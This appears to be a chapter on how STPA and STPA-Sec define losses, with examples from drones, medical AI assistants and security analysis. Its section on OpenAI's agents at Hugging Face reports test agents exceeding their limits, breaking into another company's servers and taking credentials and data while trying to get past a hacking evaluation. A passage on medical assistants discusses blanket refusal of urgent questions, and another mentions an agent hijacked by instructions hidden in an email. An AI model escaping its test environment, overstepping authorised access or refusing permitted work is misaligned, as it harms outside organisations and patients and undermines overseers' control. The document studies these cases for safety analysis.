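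The delivery van's fuel spill was an accident. A data centre that trains AI models also affects the environment by using electricity and cooling water every day, but its owners planned this use and nothing has gone wrong. The definitions differ more on planned effects like these than on spills.

| Definition | Accidental fuel spill | Planned effects of electricity use |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, STPA | Yes | Yes, if a stakeholder finds them unacceptable |
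| Mishap, Department of Defense | Yes | Yes, if they damage the environment |
| AI incident, OECD | Yes | Yes, if they harm the environment |
| Harm, Guide 51, IEC 61508 and ISO 14971 | Yes | Yes by the wording, but seldom in practice |
| Harm, ISO 26262 | Only if it affects health | Only if they affect health |
| Serious incident, EU AI Act | If serious | Probably not |
| Catastrophic risk, California and New York | Only as property damage above $1 billion, and only by a listed route | No |

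The three standards that count environmental damage do not require anything to have gone wrong, so their wording covers planned effects. But IEC 61508 mainly concerns whether safety systems work when needed, and an analyst applying it has little reason to examine electricity use. The EU AI Act requires an "incident or malfunctioning", which hardly describes the normal operation of a data centre. It separately requires providers of general-purpose models to document how much energy their models consume, but does not treat the effects of that consumption as a harm to report.

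Even under STPA, electricity use is not a loss, because most people object only to its possible effects, such as a warmer climate, polluted air or a river with too little water for its fish. It is not a hazard either, since a data centre has to use electricity to do its job, just as an aircraft has to fly. The analyst needs to find an avoidable state that makes these effects worse. "The data centre runs its diesel generators while grid power is available" would be a hazard that can lead to polluted air. "The data centre takes more water in a dry month than the river can spare" would be a hazard for the fish.

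Climate damage is harder to handle this way, because no one can trace a particular flood to a particular data centre. Some of the practitioners Rismani and colleagues interviewed asked how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm, or decide where it should end. The system boundary can leave out the climate, just as the nuclear plant's boundary left out the wind. A developer controls the size of the model it trains, where and when it trains it, and often which electricity it buys. It can list climate damage as a loss and set a limit on emissions as a safety constraint. Because the damage also depends on everyone else's emissions, the analysis cannot determine that limit, and the developer has to take it from a regulator or a public commitment.

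## Mission losses

A system's mission is the purpose for which someone operates it, and a mission loss is a failure to achieve that purpose. A mission loss can occur without harm to people, property or the environment. If a weather satellite sends back no data, for example, nobody is hurt, but the people who paid for it have lost something they value.

### Failed missions and failed parts

*A Systems Approach for Eliciting Mission-Centric Security Requirements* (Carter, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2017) analyses the mission of a small military drone that films an area so commanders know what an enemy is doing there. The drone's designers said that losing GPS would weaken the mission but not necessarily end it, because the drone could switch to inertial navigation, which works out its position from its own movements. Its commanders said that losing the video would end the mission. The mission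 can also fail when nothing is broken, for example if a commander sends the drone to the wrong valley.

| | Mission achieved | Mission lost |
|---|---|---|
| A part fails | GPS fails, inertial navigation takes over | Camera fails, no video |
| Every part works | Clear video of the right area | Clear video of the wrong area |

Reliability is the probability that a part or system performs its specified function for a given time under given conditions. A more reliable camera would prevent the failure in the top right of the table, but not the one below it. Leveson likewise separates reliability from safety, noting that some scenarios are unreliable but safe and others are reliable but unsafe.

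She also defines safety as the absence of losses and counts mission loss among them. Taken literally, this definition makes the silent weather satellite unsafe, but most people don't use the word that way. It is clearer to say which loss has occurred.

### Mission loss in the military standard

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* leaves mission loss out of its definition of a mishap, although Leveson's slides attribute a list that includes it to the standard. Under the standard's definition, a mishap has occurred if the drone crashes, because the equipment is damaged, but not if the drone returns intact with no usable video.

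The foreword of an earlier edition, the Department of Defense's *Standard Practice for System Safety* (2000), doesn't support the longer list either. It commits the department to protecting people, equipment and public property "while executing its mission of national defense", so the mission isn't one of the things to be protected. The Department of the Air Force repeats the same harms in its definition of a hazard and also leaves out the mission. Leveson's list is probably her own extension of the standard. An analyst who wants to include mission loss can cite the STPA Handbook, but not the military definition.

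### From a mission statement to a list of losses

Carter and colleagues begin with a structured discussion called the War Room. Analysts lead the discussion, which should include system designers, commanders, operators and maintenance technicians. The analysts ask about the mission's goals and sub-goals, what would count as success, why the mission might fail, and which outcomes would be unacceptable. They then ask "what if" questions, such as what an operator would do if the drone lost some function in flight. From the answers, the analysts learn which functions the mission depends on and what could replace them. For example, the commanders said that without video from the drone they would have to get the information some other way, perhaps by sending soldiers.

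The discussion produces four things:

- a description of the mission in plain language
- an account of how the system will be used in it
- a list of the functions or components that the mission cannot do without
- a set of unacceptable outcomes.

The analysts write the mission statement in two parts, a task and the higher purpose that the task serves. The drone's task is to gather and pass on information by filming an area, and its purpose is to support the commander's activities there. The War Room led to three losses:

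- people, equipment or other resources lost because information was wrong, inaccurate or absent
- loss of classified or sensitive technology, knowledge or systems
- valuable equipment, personnel or civilians lost because someone lost control of the system.

The first loss comes from the mission's purpose. Failure at the task is classed one level below the losses, as two hazards in which the commander has no information or has wrong information. This works better than the Handbook's surveillance drone example, where the hazard merely restated the mission loss. Commanders object to missing video mainly because an enemy they have not seen may attack, so when there is no enemy, missing video may cause no loss. A third hazard is losing control of the drone over enemy territory. The worst case is a landing that barely damages the drone, because the enemy can then study its technology.

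The first and third losses both name a cause, which Leveson and Thomas advise against. Without the causes, the two losses would largely overlap. The criteria for success and failure also conflict. The commanders said that the mission succeeds if the drone sends clear, continuous video of the area, whatever the video shows, and fails if the drone misses a real threat. If the enemy is hiding under trees, the same flight could meet both criteria. The failure criterion is closer to the mission's purpose, so the loss should follow from it.

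One of the most useful results is a constraint requiring the planner to choose an area that fully covers any operation needing reconnaissance. Carter and colleagues also conclude that protecting the integrity of the video should come first. The same drone might need different protection on a different mission.

Only two commanders, two designers and the analyst took part. None of them flew or repaired the drone, although operators would be the best people to ask what they would do in an emergency. The mission was also hypothetical, and nobody tested whether the constraints would make a real mission more likely to succeed.

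Bakirtzis, Carter and colleagues (2017), in *MISSION AWARE*, widen the discussion to include the mission's owner, attack specialists and experts on the cost of buying the system. They also have analysts draw separate networks of mission requirements, system functions and components, then link each requirement to the functions and components that fulfil it. If a component has a weakness, the analysts can follow these links back to see which requirements an attacker could violate by exploiting it.

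The security review leaves out components that no requirement depends on. This saves work unless every component is linked to a requirement. However, the review can miss important components if the requirements are incomplete. If an aircraft's only requirement were filming, the review would leave out the lights that warn other aircraft, because the camera works without them. Avoiding collisions has to be a requirement too.

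### Google's pilot study

An online service's mission is to work when its users need it, though some failure is usually tolerable. Reliability engineers at Google use "error budgets" to set how much failure a service may have over a period. A service that promises to be available 99.9 per cent of the time may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Stakeholders who list "loss of service" as a mission loss therefore have to say how long an interruption they will accept, and for whom.

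An article by Google engineers for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, describes a mission loss in which no part broke. Google gives many of its internal services a quota of computing resources. A program called the quota rightsizer reduces the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the rightsizer received a figure that was far too low for a critical service, and calculated a new quota well below what the service was using. Google's software delayed the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but never notified anyone that it was pending. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage.

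The rightsizer processed the figure it received as its designers intended. In STPA's terms, reducing a quota below what the service needed was an unsafe control action, and the rightsizer's process model was wrong because its feedback was wrong. The engineers had paid much more attention to the program's calculations than to the data it relied on. The system was in a hazardous state for weeks before the outage, so the engineers would have had time to prevent the loss if they had known about the hazard.

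Google had also tried STPA in a pilot study on service reliability. Mylius reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. He cites a 2021 Google document by Falzone and STPA Handbook co-author Thomas for the claim that the defects the engineers found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if the analysis had come first. This presumably means that fixing the defects would have prevented the incidents.

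This is weak evidence. Mylius reports the result second-hand and does not identify the incidents. Thomas helped to develop the method, so he was not an independent judge of it. A cause is also easier to find once an incident has happened, and the claim assumes that somebody would have fixed each defect in time. No second team used another method for the same five months, so STPA's contribution cannot be separated from the engineers' own skill. Still, the pilot makes it plausible that a small team can find serious defects in a large software system.

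Google's later claims are larger but have the same problem. In the USENIX article, the engineers say they have found hundreds of scenarios with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis, but they do not show how many would have led to an outage. In *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, a summary of a conference talk, Klein (2025) says his team at Google has prevented major incidents, but he gives no figures. The estimate of a few engineer-weeks may also understate the effort, because engineers first have to learn the method. Google found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop.

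### AI systems that refuse

If a list of losses includes only harm that an AI system causes by acting, a system that always refuses will look perfectly safe. For example, a health service might run an AI medical assistant at night to answer patients' questions by text. Its developers, worried about dangerous advice, might list only one loss, "patient harmed by wrong advice".

Two versions of an AI system are compared on 1,000 urgent medical questions. The first answers them all, and its wrong advice harms 10 patients. The second always replies that it cannot give medical advice. This prevents harm from wrong advice, but 50 patients wait until morning and are harmed by the delay.

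| Loss on the list | Version that answers | Version that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Patient harmed by wrong advice | 10 | 0 |
| Death or injury | 10 | 50 |
| Patient without usable guidance in time | 10 | 1,000 |

The developers' wording favours refusal because it includes a cause. Defining the loss as "death or injury" corrects this, since a patient can be injured by getting no answer as well as by bad advice. Those 50 patients suffered both an injury and a mission loss. The other 950 were unharmed but got no help, so they count only as mission losses. They matter for safety too, because people who get no answer to one question may not ask the next.

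Not every refusal is a mission loss. Suppose a parent writes that her child has swallowed some of his grandfather's heart tablets. The assistant might decline to say whether the amount is dangerous, but tell her to call an ambulance and give her the number. It has failed if its mission is "to answer patients' questions", but succeeded if its mission is to tell patients what care they need so that they get it in time. The two-part mission statement that Carter and colleagues recommend would help here because it requires developers to write down what the answers are for.

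STPA can treat a refusal like any other missing command. Telling the parent to call an ambulance is a control action, and the assistant can fail to give it, give it when nobody is ill, give it too late, or stop halfway through the instructions. But the analyst will record the missing advice as unsafe only if it leads to a listed hazard, such as "a patient with an urgent condition has not been told to seek care". That hazard must itself trace back to a loss.

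Shutting a system down is often a good way to satisfy a safety constraint. One of Leveson's example constraints is that a plant must not release toxic chemicals, and operators can often satisfy it by stopping production. Another is that an aircraft must keep enough lift to stay in the air, which pilots cannot ensure by switching everything off. The medical assistant is more like the aircraft when a question is urgent, because it has to do its job to keep the patient safe.

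Mylius's analysis of a coding agent inside an AI company includes one mission loss, "loss of R&D productivity", which he illustrates with an agent that is no longer helpful. Several of his unsafe control actions concern safeguards that interfere with the agent's work. The security team might shut the agent down when no data had leaked, or keep it shut down for too long after an investigation. The software around the agent might wipe its memory while the agent was working on a complex problem.

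The published analysis does not follow these cases further because it focuses on the theft of intellectual property. It shows four of the 18 hazards, none of which can lead to the loss of productivity, so a company that used only those four could meet every resulting constraint by never switching the agent on.

### Weapons and unintended engagements

A weapon's mission is to cause destruction that would count as a loss in other systems. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) distinguishes a weapon's losses from its successes with the term "unintended engagement", which roughly means an attack on people or things that nobody meant to attack. The directive sets guidelines meant to make failures that could lead to such attacks less likely and less harmful. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones, which can select and attack targets without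 further human intervention once activated.

The 2012 version of the directive, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, lists many possible causes of "failures", including human error, software errors, cyberattacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. But an unanticipated situation need not involve anything that has failed. The navy aircraft that fired a live missile during a test is a similar case, since its software worked as designed.

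An unintended engagement is not quite a loss in STPA's sense, because it describes an attack and not the resulting harm. If the attack kills someone, the loss is the death. Carter and colleagues give a clearer chain for an armed drone:

- Loss: friendly forces are killed or injured.
- Hazard: friendly forces are inside the targeting area.
- Safety constraint: nobody gives the command to fire while they are there.
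- Loss scenario: an attack on the operator's sensor hides them, and the operator fires.

The list of losses for an armed drone must also include civilian deaths, whether or not the planners foresaw them. Military analysts leave out the deaths of the people the drone is meant to kill only because they do not count those people as stakeholders. Whether it is right to attack them is a question of law and ethics, and the analysts take the answer as given.

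If the list of losses contained only unintended deaths, the safest weapon would be one that never fired. The list therefore also needs a mission loss, such as "an attack that the weapon should have stopped gets through". The Department of Defense's 2023 directive similarly requires a weapon to have proved effective and reliable under realistic conditions, as well as to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

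Leveson's account of a US missile defence system shows that preventing one kind of loss can make the other more likely. In 2005, shortly before deployment, two people who did not know the system spent five months applying STPA to it. They found so many ways it could launch inadvertently that deployment was delayed by six months. If the system could have stopped a missile during those months, the delay left people less protected against attack. Leveson names only inadvertent launch as a hazard, and an interceptor that could not launch at all would have avoided it.

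### Whether performance then competes with safety

Listing mission losses alongside deaths and injuries could weaken protection against death and injury. Mission losses are often frequent and easy to count. A health service can count every question its AI assistant left unanswered, but may go years without a death it can trace to the assistant. If both count as losses, a manager can argue that a safety measure also causes losses, and will often have better figures than the safety engineer.

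Putting the mission on the list of losses risks letting it take priority over safety, but leaving it off does not remove that risk. The military standard of 2000 included a commitment to protect the environment as far as practical, but only "within mission requirements", so the mission took priority over the environment even though it was not among the things to protect. Leveson includes conflicting goals and pressure to produce among the conditions that lead to operator error, and says that systems can drift towards greater risk as people seek efficiency. When the mission is on the list, analysts have to record which safety measures threaten it, and other stakeholders can challenge what they write.

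Leveson also distinguishes a system's goals from the constraints that limit how it may achieve them. Air traffic controllers, for example, try to reduce delays, but they may not let two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation, however long the queue. Stakeholders can treat other missions the same way, by setting fixed safety constraints and asking designers to reduce mission losses without violating them.

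One constraint on the medical assistant might be that it never recommends a dose for a child without knowing the child's weight. If death and injury were the only losses, the developers might satisfy this constraint by making it refuse all questions about children's doses, unless they noticed that refusing can also lead to injury. The mission loss gives them a reason to make the assistant ask for the weight or connect the parent to a nurse.

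The objection is stronger against an analysis that considers only the mission. Carter and colleagues say that analysts may ignore a vulnerability if it has no effect on the mission's outcome. If an attacker could crash the drone into a village after it had sent all its video, the mission would already have succeeded, so by that rule the analysts could leave the vulnerability in place. Their own list prevents this because it includes the loss of civilians. But fixed constraints cannot settle every conflict. If the medical assistant will harm some patients by answering and others by refusing, the stakeholders have to decide how to weigh those losses against each other.

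## Security and data losses

A security loss is a loss caused by unauthorised access, disclosure, alteration or use, whether or not anyone intended it. Security specialists have traditionally looked for such losses by starting with threats (the people who might attack a system and the methods they might use). STPA-Sec, an extension of STPA for security, starts with the losses and considers attackers only in its last step.

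### Losses before threats

*Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) presented STPA-Sec as a way for security specialists to benefit from recent advances in safety engineering. Young and Leveson argue that both professions face the same challenge of preventing losses, "be they operational, financial or mission losses". A threat can cause a loss only if the system can enter a state that the threat can exploit. Designers have little influence over who attacks the system, but they can keep it out of such states.

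Starting with losses is also practical, because losses are fewer than threats and change more slowly. A bank cannot list everyone who might attack it next year, but it knows that it doesn't want to lose its customers' money. Yu, Wagner and Luo (2020), in *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, add that controlling one weakness may stop several threats, including unknown ones. They compare this to strengthening a castle's walls regardless of who the enemy is.

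STPA-Sec keeps the four steps of STPA and adds deliberate attacks to the causes that analysts look for in step four. It also calls the system states that analysts identify in step one "vulnerabilities" instead of "hazards". "Hazard" is clearer, because many security specialists use "vulnerability" for a specific flaw, such as a bug in a login page, which STPA would treat as a cause. Yu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for both the states in step one and the scenarios in step four.

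*STPA-Sec Analysis for DevSecOps Reference Design* (Feighery, Reule and colleagues, 2021) examines a US military design for a software pipeline, the chain of people and tools that builds, tests and releases software. Attackers appear late in the analysis. The paper lists three losses: loss of reputation or trust, failure to meet operational needs, and compromise of critical data. One of its five hazards is a lack of control over sensitive information.

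The analysis then covered 67 control actions, including security monitoring. Monitoring is hazardous if it is missing, starts too late or stops too soon, because unauthorised activity then goes undetected. It is also hazardous if it uses up the system's computing resources. An adversary appears explicitly only in the final step, in a scenario where an attacker learns how the monitoring works, manipulates it and gets in unnoticed.

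A fault could lead to the same hazard. If a software update switched the monitoring off by mistake, an employee could copy sensitive files to the wrong place without anyone noticing. Feighery and colleagues' constraint that monitoring must be uninterrupted covers faulty updates as well as attacks.

Their list of losses is less useful than their procedure. They link 13 of the 15 possible hazard-loss pairs, so the losses barely distinguish one hazard from another. One hazard, the inability to deliver functional software, nearly restates the loss of operational needs. They leave "actual, meaningful requirements" for more specific systems to future work. Carter and colleagues used a modified STPA-Sec for their military drone and identified more specific losses by first asking commanders what the mission was for.

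### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists commonly classify breaches by three properties:

- Confidentiality: only people with permission can read the information.
- Integrity: the information is accurate and complete, and nobody has changed it without permission.
- Availability: people with permission can use the information or system when they need it.

A breach of one of these properties is not necessarily a loss. Suppose an outsider gets into a hospital's network and reads restricted files containing next week's canteen menu and a patient's HIV test result. Both are breaches of confidentiality, but nobody minds that the outsider read the menu. The patient would object to a stranger reading her test result even if he never used it, so for her the disclosure is itself a loss.

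If the outsider also reads a doctor's password, that is a hazard. People want passwords to be secret only because of what someone could do with them, and the hospital can remove the danger by changing the password before anyone uses it.

To describe a breach as a loss, an analyst has to state what was valued and who valued it. "Breach of confidentiality of patient records" omits both. The patient's loss might be "a patient's diagnosis becomes known to someone she has not agreed to tell", while the hospital's might be "the hospital pays a fine". The patient's wording also covers a nurse who has permission to read every record and looks up her neighbour out of curiosity. A security specialist who checked only the nurse's permissions would find no breach.

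Yu and colleagues use the three properties to find hazards, not losses. Their case study is a system that lets drivers lock and unlock a car with a phone. They identify three hazards:

- The car fails to lock and the driver doesn't notice (integrity).
- The car fails to lock or unlock and the driver notices (availability).
- Sensitive information leaks (confidentiality).

These hazards lead to two losses: loss of the car with its contents, and damage to the manufacturer's reputation. A leak matters only if it helps a thief or embarrasses the manufacturer. If the leaked data show when the driver is usually away from home, her loss of privacy doesn't count. Yu and colleagues link the second hazard only to reputational damage, so a driver who cannot open her car in a snowstorm has not suffered a loss under this analysis. Their general list of losses includes life, injury and sensitive information,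 so it could have covered the harm to both drivers.

### Four breaches of AI systems

Security discussions about AI often treat the following four breaches as losses, but only one of them is usually a loss in itself:

- Stolen model weights: someone copies the numbers that a model learned in training, which are enough to run the model on other computers.
- Leaked personal data: an AI system reveals information about people to someone who should not have it.
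- Poisoned training data: someone alters or adds training examples so that the model learns something wrong.
- A hijacked agent: an AI agent follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

The table gives a possible wording for the losses that each breach can lead to.

| Breach | Usual category | Well-worded loss | Who suffers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen model weights | Hazard | A competitor sells services that use the developer's model | Developer |
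| | | Death or injury | The public |
| Leaked personal data | Loss | A person's diagnosis becomes known to someone she has not agreed to tell | Patients |
| Poisoned training data | Cause | A patient with cancer does not receive treatment in time | Patients |
| Hijacked agent | Cause | Money leaves a customer's account without her consent | Customers |

"Loss of model weights" would be a poor entry because it could mean either theft or deletion. After a theft, the developer still has the weights but no longer controls who uses them, whereas after a deletion nobody has them. Extra backups protect against deletion but give a thief more places to look. A developer who values being the only one with the weights can list "someone outside the company holds a copy of the weights" as a loss in itself. For the public, the same theft is still a hazard, as in Carlucci and colleagues' analysis.

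The entry "death or injury" doesn't mention theft, so analysts also have to consider other ways the model could help someone cause harm. For example, a paying customer might use it to injure people.

If the hospital listed "poisoned training data" as a loss, its analysts would look for saboteurs. They might not check whether tired radiologists had mislabelled some of the X-rays, although the model would learn the same mistakes from those labels. If the hospital instead listed "a patient with cancer does not receive treatment in time", they would have to consider both causes. If the hospital finds poisoned data before training, it may lose only a few days' work.

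A hijacked agent can cause the same kind of loss as an agent that makes a mistake. An agent that pays invoices might send money to a criminal because of an instruction hidden in an email, or to the wrong supplier because it misread a number. Requiring a person to approve payments to new accounts would help in both cases. The agent might also send out private documents, so the list of losses needs an entry for that too.

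### Security defined by assets

NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, brings security closer to STPA by defining it through losses. Security is freedom from conditions that can cause "a loss of assets with unacceptable consequences". An asset is anything of value, and stakeholders decide which assets and consequences count. NIST groups assets into six classes:

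- material resources and infrastructure
- the system's capability
- people
- intellectual property
- data and information
- intangible assets that depend on the others, such as reputation and trust.

NIST says it chose the definition to match a prevailing definition of safety. It also assesses each loss separately from its cause. If confidential data appear on a public website, the loss is the same whether a thief or a careless employee put them there.

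For NIST, a loss means that someone takes away or destroys an asset, or that its owner fails to keep it in the desired state. This resembles the definition in Ahlbrecht and colleagues' table of STPA terms. But unlike STPA, NIST treats the consequences separately, so a loss may have none that matter. One of its examples is a flat tyre on a vehicle used only for off-road trips, when nobody has a trip planned. STPA would not count this as a loss if nobody minded the flat tyre.

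An analyst who moves from NIST's method to STPA should therefore look at the consequence as well as the asset. In another of NIST's examples, someone steals or accidentally discloses data describing a machining method that no other company has, and the owner loses market share and its competitive advantage. In STPA, the analyst would probably list "loss of competitive advantage" as the loss and the exposed data as the hazard.

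The asset classes make a useful checklist, but they have gaps. Water and fuel count as physical resources, while wildlife has no class. The class for people includes those "affected by the system" under the term "personnel", which usually means employees and so is a poor fit for people who live next to a factory.

NIST also distinguishes preventing a loss from limiting it, for example by stopping it from spreading or by recovering the asset. Recovery works better for integrity and availability than for confidentiality. A hospital can restore altered or deleted records from a backup, but it cannot undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis. Safety constraints for confidential data therefore need to focus on preventing disclosure or limiting how many records one breach can expose.

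In *System Security*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, Winstead, Chan and Willett use nearly the same definition but write "undesired consequences" instead of "unacceptable" ones. This sets a lower threshold, because people may accept consequences they don't want, such as a small scratch on a car. They argue that all stakeholders can understand losses, and that people usually care about the effects of an attack more than the attack itself. They also name STPA as an analysis that security could share with other disciplines.

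### Loss-driven systems engineering

*A Framework for Viewing Quality Attributes from the Lens of Loss*, another article in the same reference, extends this idea beyond security. Loss-driven systems engineering brings together the specialities that deal with possible losses, including safety, security and resilience (roughly, a system's ability to keep working or recover when something goes wrong). Each speciality considers certain assets, losses, sources of trouble, ways of coping, and parts of the system and its surroundings. Brtis, who wrote the article, proposes combining these into one set, so that the exact boundary between safety and security no longer matters.

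The advantage of a shared list of losses is easiest to see when specialists want opposite things. In a power cut, a safety engineer may want the doors of a hospital's records room to unlock so that nobody is trapped in a fire, while a security engineer may want them to stay locked so that nobody can take the records. If both work from a list that contains "death or injury" and "patient's diagnosis disclosed", they can find the conflict during design. They might choose doors that always open from the inside but need a key from the outside.

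There is little evidence that this approach saves work or prevents losses. Brtis describes benefits that he expects, and the application he cites is a thought experiment about a vehicle for rescuing astronauts. He also reports that there are organisational barriers and that teams tend not to share information. These sources are also not independent of one another. Winstead co-wrote the NIST guide and contributed to Feighery and colleagues' analysis, and Brtis takes many of his design principles from Winstead's work.

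### Losses that do not follow a command

STPA's control structure shows commands and feedback, but information can leave a system without being either. Suppose the hospital's database copies every patient record to a second server each night for a research project that ended years ago. Nobody uses the copy to control anything, so an analyst might leave it out of the diagram. The analysis could then miss a serious leak if outsiders can read the second server.

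Yu and colleagues report two earlier criticisms of this kind. Schmittner, Ma and Puschner found that STPA-Sec leaves out data exchanges not directly connected to process control, cannot cover properties such as confidentiality, and lacks guidance on deliberate causes. Torkildson, Li and Johnsen found that it can miss essential security problems and recommended combining it with threat models based on data flows.

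Yu and colleagues propose an extension of STPA called STPA-DFSec. Analysts still begin with losses, but they replace the control structure with a diagram of how data move between functions. Each function receives inputs, processes them and passes on outputs. Analysts ask whether a hazard could arise if a function does not run, runs under the wrong conditions or runs at the wrong time. They then look for causes in the function itself, its inputs, the way other functions call it, the available computing resources and the communication links.

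In the car-key study, the team applied both methods to the same system. Every loss scenario from STPA-Sec matched one from the data-flow method, which also identified others. In one, an attacker occupies the computing resources so the key takes too long to work. STPA-Sec was better at showing when a problem would occur, such as when the car's door controller registers with the server, while the data-flow method showed which function it would occur in.

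This comparison only partly supports the criticism. The same people carried out both analyses, as they acknowledge, and they studied only one system. Their example of a scenario that STPA-Sec missed involves a delay rather than a leak. The STPA-Sec analysis did identify a possible leak, in which the door controller registers in a way that risks exposing data. The study therefore doesn't show that STPA-Sec overlooks confidentiality, but the criticism still holds for data that no command uses, like the hospital's old copies.

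The team also excluded development errors and random hardware failures from the study. This was reasonable for comparing two security methods, but it left out one of STPA-Sec's main attractions, that analysts can deal with faults and attacks together.

An analysis can miss hazards if its list of losses is incomplete, even with a better diagram. Both analyses started from the same two losses, which didn't include loss of the driver's privacy, so neither could trace a leak to that loss. Drawing the data flows would show the hospital's nightly copy, but the analyst would have a reason to call the copy hazardous only if it could lead to a listed loss.

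### Attackers who adapt

Bad weather doesn't change its behaviour because an engineer has built a better valve, but an attacker may study the valve and look for a way round it. This leads to an objection to starting with losses:

1. A hazard is a state that leads to a loss in some worst-case environment.
2. Attackers are part of that environment, and they adapt to whatever safeguards they find.
3. How bad the worst case can get therefore depends on what attackers can do.
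4. An analyst therefore needs to understand threats from the beginning.

An attacker with unlimited powers could bribe every employee and break every code, so almost any state would be a hazard. Analysts therefore have to limit the powers they assume an attacker has, which requires knowing something about real attackers. For example, whether "the records are encrypted with a short key" is a hazard depends on how much computing power an attacker has. It may also depend on what future attackers can do, since a thief can keep encrypted records until someone finds a way to read them.

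Attackers also make it risky to rely on probabilities. Suppose two safeguards fail independently, each on one day in 1,000. Both will fail on the same day about once in a million days, or 2,700 years. But an attacker who knows how to switch off both can do so at any time. STPA-Sec handles this fairly well because analysts keep a scenario on the list even if it would rarely happen by chance.

The fourth point goes too far, because people can name losses without knowing who might cause them. The patient can object to a stranger reading her diagnosis without knowing anything about hackers. Threats matter when analysts decide which states are hazardous, and even more when they look for causes and choose safeguards. Yu and colleagues' castle has the same limitation. A wall that keeps out soldiers with ladders may not withstand cannon, so the defenders have to find out whether the enemy has cannon.

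Young and Leveson say STPA-Sec augments traditional security methods, which suggests they don't want to discard knowledge of threats. NIST advises focusing on the effect rather than the cause, because nobody can know every form of adversity. The two positions are compatible if analysts write the losses first, bring in people who understand attacks by step four at the latest, and revisit the hazards and scenarios when attackers learn something new.

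### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face did not yet know which AI model had carried out the intrusion, but it could already describe much of what the intruder had accessed.

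*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) summarises OpenAI's finding that its agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and gained full control of at least one machine. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later statement that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with two sets of hacking tests. The agents read no customer records other than operational data about searches.

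The main losses were therefore:

- Hugging Face lost the secrecy of internal data and sole control of its servers, and its staff had to rebuild the affected machines.
- Some of its customers lost the secrecy of their datasets or search records.
- The makers of the hacking tests may have lost some of the tests' value, if the datasets contained solutions.
- OpenAI lost time, since in August it was still pausing some model work and delaying a release.

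The stolen credentials are better treated as a hazard than a loss, because Hugging Face could revoke them. The company reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. It advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution, which made some extra work even for people whose data were safe. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reports that an agent also accessed four accounts on other public services, so the owners of those accounts were stakeholders too.

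Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. "A defender cannot analyse an attack in time" would be a sensible mission loss for the providers of the commercial models to add.

According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), the research institute METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack over six days. The agents were trying to get past a hacking evaluation. Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had said the models were not acting with malicious intent. Hugging Face's losses are the same whether the incident is described as an attack, as Hugging Face experienced it, or as something closer to an accident during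 testing, as it was for OpenAI.

Most of what the public knows about the losses comes from the two companies, both of which have reasons to understate the damage. METR carried out its review with Redwood Research, another research organisation. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had requested the review and limited it to events between 7 and 13 July. The review focuses on how the agents worked together, so it is not a full independent account of who lost what.

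The developer-only lists described earlier, by Carlucci and colleagues and by Mylius, would not have included Hugging Face's losses. The closest entries concern the developer's own reputation, legal standing and control over its infrastructure. An analyst could still have identified the right hazard, that agents under test act outside the test environment, and linked it to the developer's reputation.

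But the developer's losses give less reason to protect outsiders once the hazard has occurred. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion. If the list included "another organisation's systems or data are accessed without its permission", the analyst would also have to ask how the developer would notice such an intrusion and warn the victim.

A longer list of losses might also change how people interpret early signs. OpenAI's technical report describes agents communicating with one another in unexpected ways in May, and an outage in early July after agents compromised internal software. If the list covered only the developer's losses, the outage would count mainly as lost productivity, which ends when the software works again. Adding losses to outsiders would also make the outage a warning that agents could get past the limits set for them. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could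 have prompted an earlier response. This doesn't show that a better list would have prevented the intrusion, since people can miss a warning for other reasons.

NIST's approach would cover the Hugging Face break-in only if developers interpreted it broadly. NIST tells stakeholders to consider assets that "they do not own but must protect". This clearly includes customer data that a company stores, but OpenAI was not storing anything for Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The STPA Handbook says a loss can be anything unacceptable to any stakeholder. That covers the case more directly, as long as the developer counts outsiders as stakeholders.

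The month before the intrusion, an OpenAI agent had gained access to non-public files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Access to non-public files is a breach of confidentiality, but the loss depends on what the files contained. If they contained patients' claims, the patients lost some of their privacy. If they contained only internal instructions, the loss would fall mainly on the agency and might be small. A list of only the developer's losses would have included neither loss.

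## Ranking losses and trading them off

A measure that prevents one loss can make another more likely. The farm cooperative could protect the village from drifting pesticide by leaving a wide strip of crop unsprayed, but disease in that strip would go untreated. Even without such conflicts, engineers have limited time and must decide which hazards to work on first. Ranking deaths above crop losses is enough to set that order. To decide how wide the strip should be, the stakeholders must also agree on how much crop they would give up for a given reduction in risk to the villagers.

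Leveson and Thomas suggest that stakeholders rank the losses. Every later result traces back to at least one loss, so the ranking also applies to hazards, constraints and scenarios. For example, if death ranks above a failed mission, the hazard "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" ranks above "satellite is unable to collect scientific data".

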